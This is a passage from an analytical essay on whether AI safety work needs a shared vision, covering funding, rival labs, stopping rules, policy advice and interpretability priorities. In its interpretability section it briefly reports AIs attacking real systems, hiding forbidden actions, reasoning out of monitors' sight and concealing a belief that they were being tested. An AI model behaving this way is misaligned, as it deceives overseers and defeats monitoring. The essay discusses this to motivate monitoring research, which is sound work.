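| One decisive task | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Research assistants | 10 | 70% | 10% |
| Sovereign AI | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Halt | 1 | 10% | 70% |
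| Weighted value | | 8.0 | 2.6 |

A and B agree on every score, but the project is worth about three times as much to A as to B. A would probably fund it, and B would probably fund something else.

But the weights should reflect what each funder expects as well as what they hope for, and evidence can bring expectations closer together. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from none in February. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there. A funder who would much prefer a halt can see that at least one leading company already relies on AI to do research, and may want people to be able to check that research in case no halt comes. The lack of a shared goal therefore distorts funding less than the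 table suggests, as long as funders separate their hopes from their forecasts.

### Rivals, stopping points and advice to governments

People who worry about AI may also undo each other's work. The best-documented case is the founding of the leading AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build AGI. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that concern about safety played at least some part in the creation of all three. Five of the 17 experts interviewed thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong.

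Anthropic's defence is that it leads a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic also races to superintelligence to have this influence, and so pushes its rivals to race too. Anyone campaigning for a slowdown then has to overcome pressure that other safety advocates helped to create.

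It is less clear that a shared picture of success would have prevented this. The founders and their critics all wanted to avoid catastrophe but disagreed about whether a careful company could make others more careful. A smaller quarrel from the interviews was similar. Hubinger complained that the company Conjecture argued against responsible scaling policies, which tie an AI developer's safeguards to what its models can do, on the grounds that they didn't go far enough. Both sides presumably wanted safer AI companies but disagreed about whether a modest rule would lead to a stricter one or take its place.

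Without an agreed goal, people may also be unable to say when to stop. Anthropic's scaling policy is a documented case of a stopping rule that was dropped. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a critic's complaint that the third version abandoned the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Senior executives and the board can veto big advances, but outsiders have to trust their judgement.

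Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect it from theft and improve its alignment, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So a company can pause without first agreeing with anyone on what the future should look like. But Anthropic set its own standard, and outsiders have no shared test for whether six weeks was enough.

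A test of that kind would mostly need better measurements of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A picture of success matters more for a later stopping point. In December, Zvi's *AI #197* described a growing discussion of what people would do with an aligned superintelligence. Many participants opposed handing the future over to it, but recognised that the pressure to do so would be strong and that the known alternatives looked even worse. Zvi concluded that if nobody can find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one, which would make the lack of a shared picture a reason to stop.

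Governments receive conflicting advice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn the United States against racing to superintelligence. They argue that the usual reason for racing, the decisive military advantage superintelligence would give its owner, also makes a race extremely dangerous. Rivals would have a reason to start a war, the winner might lose control of its AI, and a victory could undermine liberal democracy. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* (April 2026) argues that an American lead of about seven months is critical because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities.

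This conflict is partly illusory, since a government could keep advanced chips from its rivals and still decline to race. There is a sharper conflict within one company, Anthropic. Its draft bill, leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law, and the critic Nathan Calvin thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous AI. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei opposed broadly overriding state law and wanted regulators to be able to block both the training and the release of AIs that posed unacceptable risks. A company's advice can evidently change a lot within a few months, for reasons that may have little to do with its picture of the future.

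None of these cases shows a government failing to act because safety researchers contradicted one another. There is also evidence of agreement among the international bodies that governments work through. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine of these bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20, and found that they were arriving at equivalent priorities for governing AI, despite reason to expect a split along geopolitical lines. But broad priorities are easier to agree on than whether to race. Delaney and colleagues argue that the policies someone should work towards depend greatly on their strategy for the whole transition.

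### What people gain by disagreeing

Many movements make progress without agreeing on an ideal world. Adam Gleave, another expert interviewed in *Big Picture AI Safety*, works on making AI systems harder to attack. He sees many of the same technical problems in preventing present-day harms and preventing catastrophe. Both goals call for independent audits and for tests that an AI must pass before release. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares this with environmentalism, where some people care most about birds and others about rising seas, but both groups have more in common with each other than with fossil fuel companies.

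Variety also protects the field against its own mistakes. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of research meant to cover scenarios from one where safety is easy to one where it is extremely difficult. Five independent approaches are much more likely to include one that works than five copies of the same approach, just as having more developers raises the chance that one of them does something dangerous. But somebody has to recognise the approach that works, so the benefit of variety depends on a shared standard for judging results, though not necessarily on a shared picture of the future.

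A shared picture could easily be wrong. Filan recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and warned that the field might be making the same mistake with language models. Two of the other experts criticised MIRI for relying too much on idealised models of how an agent would reason. Hubinger defended that work because there were no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time. Both points can be right, and they suggest that researchers should treat as tentative any picture they form before seeing the technology.

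Wrong pictures can also spread through deference. Four of the experts thought that too many people in AI safety adopted the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. If everyone defers to the same few leaders, a consensus shows only that those leaders agree. Such a consensus would also be hard to abandon once careers and grants depended on it.

Richard Ngo goes further and doubts that researchers should choose their work by telling a story about how it will save the world. He considers it "almost axiomatic" that understanding helps, but says nobody can predict how. He sees the history of science as one of failed plans and accidental discoveries. He would rather support work that reliably adds to knowledge, such as Epoch AI's, which he distinguishes from engineering that aims to make AI as powerful as possible as fast as possible. A handful of the experts similarly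 thought that people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would have an impact.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter made the same case using Newton and Darwin as examples, arguing that they could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. One reader replied that most progress comes from ordinary work on known problems. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped to create the danger from AI.

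Ajeya Cotra answers the worry about curiosity with an analogy of cars driving through fog towards piles of gold, with spikes all around and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog lets the drivers go faster, but it is still worth doing if they are otherwise likely to hit the spikes or go over the cliff.

Ngo's argument is a convincing reason to fund some research that fits no plan. It doesn't help a funder with limited money decide what to try to understand first, and it is weaker when time is short, because a discovery with unpredictable uses may come too late to be used. It also applies much better to research than to decisions. A government deciding whether to allow a training run needs a reason connected to some outcome it wants.

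### How a deadline changed interpretability research

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently made the choice that Ngo warns about. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts produce a model's behaviour. But over the previous year it had turned towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

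One reason was that developers may be losing their easiest way of monitoring a model, which is reading its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another was that some AIs had attacked real people's systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

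*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is an example of research that quickly proved useful. It describes a tool in which one copy of a model turns the model's internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about what the numbers represent. When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

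The decision shows a plan shaping research, but the plan is mainly a deadline. Monitoring and investigating present-day models would help both people who want research assistants and people who want evidence for a halt, so the team didn't need to know which future it was working towards. The 18-month deadline does, however, rest on a forecast that AI will keep advancing quickly. If governments enforced a halt lasting decades, trying to understand neural networks fully might again be the best thing to work on.

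Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to the problems it was best placed to work on among those that must be solved for AGI to go well. Two competing companies thus arrived at much the same priorities without publicly agreeing about the future. This counts against the idea that researchers need a shared picture to coordinate, but the convergence also reduces variety, and both teams could be giving up on full understanding too early.

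Other researchers have kept working on interpretability. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported that people can now understand most neurons in even very large language models. In a preliminary study of one model, about 90% of the neuron signals examined seemed to have one main function. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* considers this an important result but thinks some of the excitement went much too far, and notes that specialists reacted more calmly than outsiders. If Cammarata is right, the field will have benefited from not everyone adopting the same deadline.

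### Whether an intermediate goal would help

In his Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill says humanity needs "a north star" for the transition to superintelligence but has none. Convergence Analysis complains more narrowly that people working on AI governance lack the clarity to choose between options for the next stage. Agreement about that stage might be enough to guide research and would leave people free to disagree about the destination.

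Carlsmith lists several possible "waystations", including a global pause, safe AI alignment researchers, enhanced human researchers and a coalition of countries that take safety seriously. Each still needs a plan for what comes next, and a good waystation makes it clear why the remaining steps become easier. People can work towards several at once. But a commenter noted that a milestone may be the final goal of one strategy and only a stage in another, so supporters of the same pause could come into conflict as soon as they achieved it.

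A more promising candidate is the condition behind Carlsmith's whole list, which is that people should never build AIs more powerful than those they can build safely. He compares the task to exploring a dark cave coated in toxic slime. Explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime (safety methods), a torch to see where it is (risk estimates), and the discipline not to walk forward until the way is clear (restraint). His strategy of using AI for safety also depends on all three.

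This would give funders A and B a common question about the project on checking AI research. Both could agree that the project improves estimates of the risk, whichever route they expect. This would also preserve variety by leaving open which methods should make AI safe, and a funder could set aside part of the budget for research of the kind Ngo wants. Carlsmith himself warns against preparing only for the worst case, because people who insist on provable safety may neglect ordinary measures that would help.

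The two funders would still disagree about how to divide the rest of the money. If B thinks nobody will learn to align a superintelligence in time, B will spend nearly all of it on the ability to hold development back, while A pays for better methods. They may also disagree about where the safe range ends. MIRI, which wants a halt, and Amodei, who wants a limited slowdown, could both sign a statement that nobody should build an AI more powerful than people can make safe, but that would not settle whether Anthropic should start training its next model in January.
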